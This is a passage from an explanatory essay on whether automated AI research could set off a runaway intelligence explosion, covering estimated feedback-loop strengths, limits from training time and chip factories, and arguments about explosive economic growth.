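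The reply that experiments will need less compute holds if researchers can keep experimenting on models of a fixed ability, but not if they need models close to the best ones. With models of a fixed ability, each efficiency gain allows more AI researchers and more experiments in the same proportion, so neither runs short. But companies use efficiency gains to make their best models more capable, so a test on one of those may need as much compute as before. Eth and Davidson accept part of this objection, which is why they lower their range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware is fixed. They put the chance of a runaway on fixed hardware at 30% to 60% if people do not slow it down.

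Claude Opus 5.5's efficient use of computing in *TasteVal* gives the reply some support, but a runaway would need gains like that to continue.

Training a new model also takes time, often months. Eth and Davidson point out that researchers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten later training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight.

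Ord thinks the time each round of the loop takes matters more than most models allow. If that time has a fixed minimum, AI's capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large each improvement is. But this limit may not help people much. If every round takes two months, and the six rounds in a year improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, AI would be about two million times better after a year. That growth is faster than exponential, and people would have only six chances to notice what was happening.

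### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's present contribution to research is enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computers. They traced a loop in which more efficient software makes models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research improves software again. The loop sustains an acceleration if the strengths of these links multiply to more than 1.

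They measured capability with Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On their figures, doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so efficiency doubles whenever research effort does. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if those 4.5 points double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. They roughly estimate that each point has added only about 9% since coding agents came into use. At that rate, 4.5 points make research about one and a half times as productive, and the loop's strength is about 0.6.

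A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. If each improvement leads to another 60% as large, the total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 and so on, or about 2.5 times the original improvement. AI could therefore roughly double the pace of research without a runaway, for as long as companies kept adding people and computers. This would fit METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic.

The 9% is a very loose estimate, partly because it relies on people's reports of how much AI helps them. It also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

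They also considered ways an acceleration might start and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and further work on that step would save almost nothing more. AI may be especially good at improvements that are quick to check, such as making code run faster. If so, progress would come in spurts until slow-to-check work, such as designing a new kind of model, became the bottleneck.

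### Chips, factories and daily life

Including computer chips in the loop makes it stronger but much slower. Eth and Davidson report an r of about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, far above the estimates for software. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chip density imply nearly the same value. This value may be somewhat too high, because chips also became cheaper as factories grew larger and workers gained experience. By this test alone, a loop in chip design would easily run away.

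But better chips have to wait for factories, as Hall pointed out in objecting to Solomonoff's model. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), this wait usually lasts years, whereas companies can use improved software almost immediately. The wait is a physical example of Ord's fixed minimum. If every round takes three years, ten rounds take thirty, however good the designers are.

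A slower, financial loop is already running. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which AI companies spend on chips and data centres to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues think this could speed up AI even if it has little effect on the rest of the economy.

For growth to run away across the whole economy, machines would have to do physical work as well as research. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines could do every job in production, output would depend only on how many machines there were and how good they were, and people could reinvest that output in more machines. Each improvement in technology would then raise the growth rate, so growth would accelerate even if new ideas kept arriving at a steady pace.

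Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments about this wider loop in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), asking whether AI that could replace most human labour might make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. The main argument in favour is that investment can add AI workers. After considering nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, they found explosive growth plausible but thought nobody should be very confident of it.

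The physical objections seem the hardest to overcome. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics limit how much more efficient power stations can become. If production needs both, the power stations eventually limit how fast it can grow. A superintelligent machine might get round some of these limits, for instance by inventing a different source of energy, but people would still have to build the equipment to use it.

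The wider loop would change daily life much more than the software loop. A runaway in software could quickly transform programming, office work and hacking, but it would not by itself build houses, generate electricity or finish a clinical trial. It might not even improve most office work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a possible "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes extremely good at improving AI and at other work that is easy to check, but not at most paid work. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.
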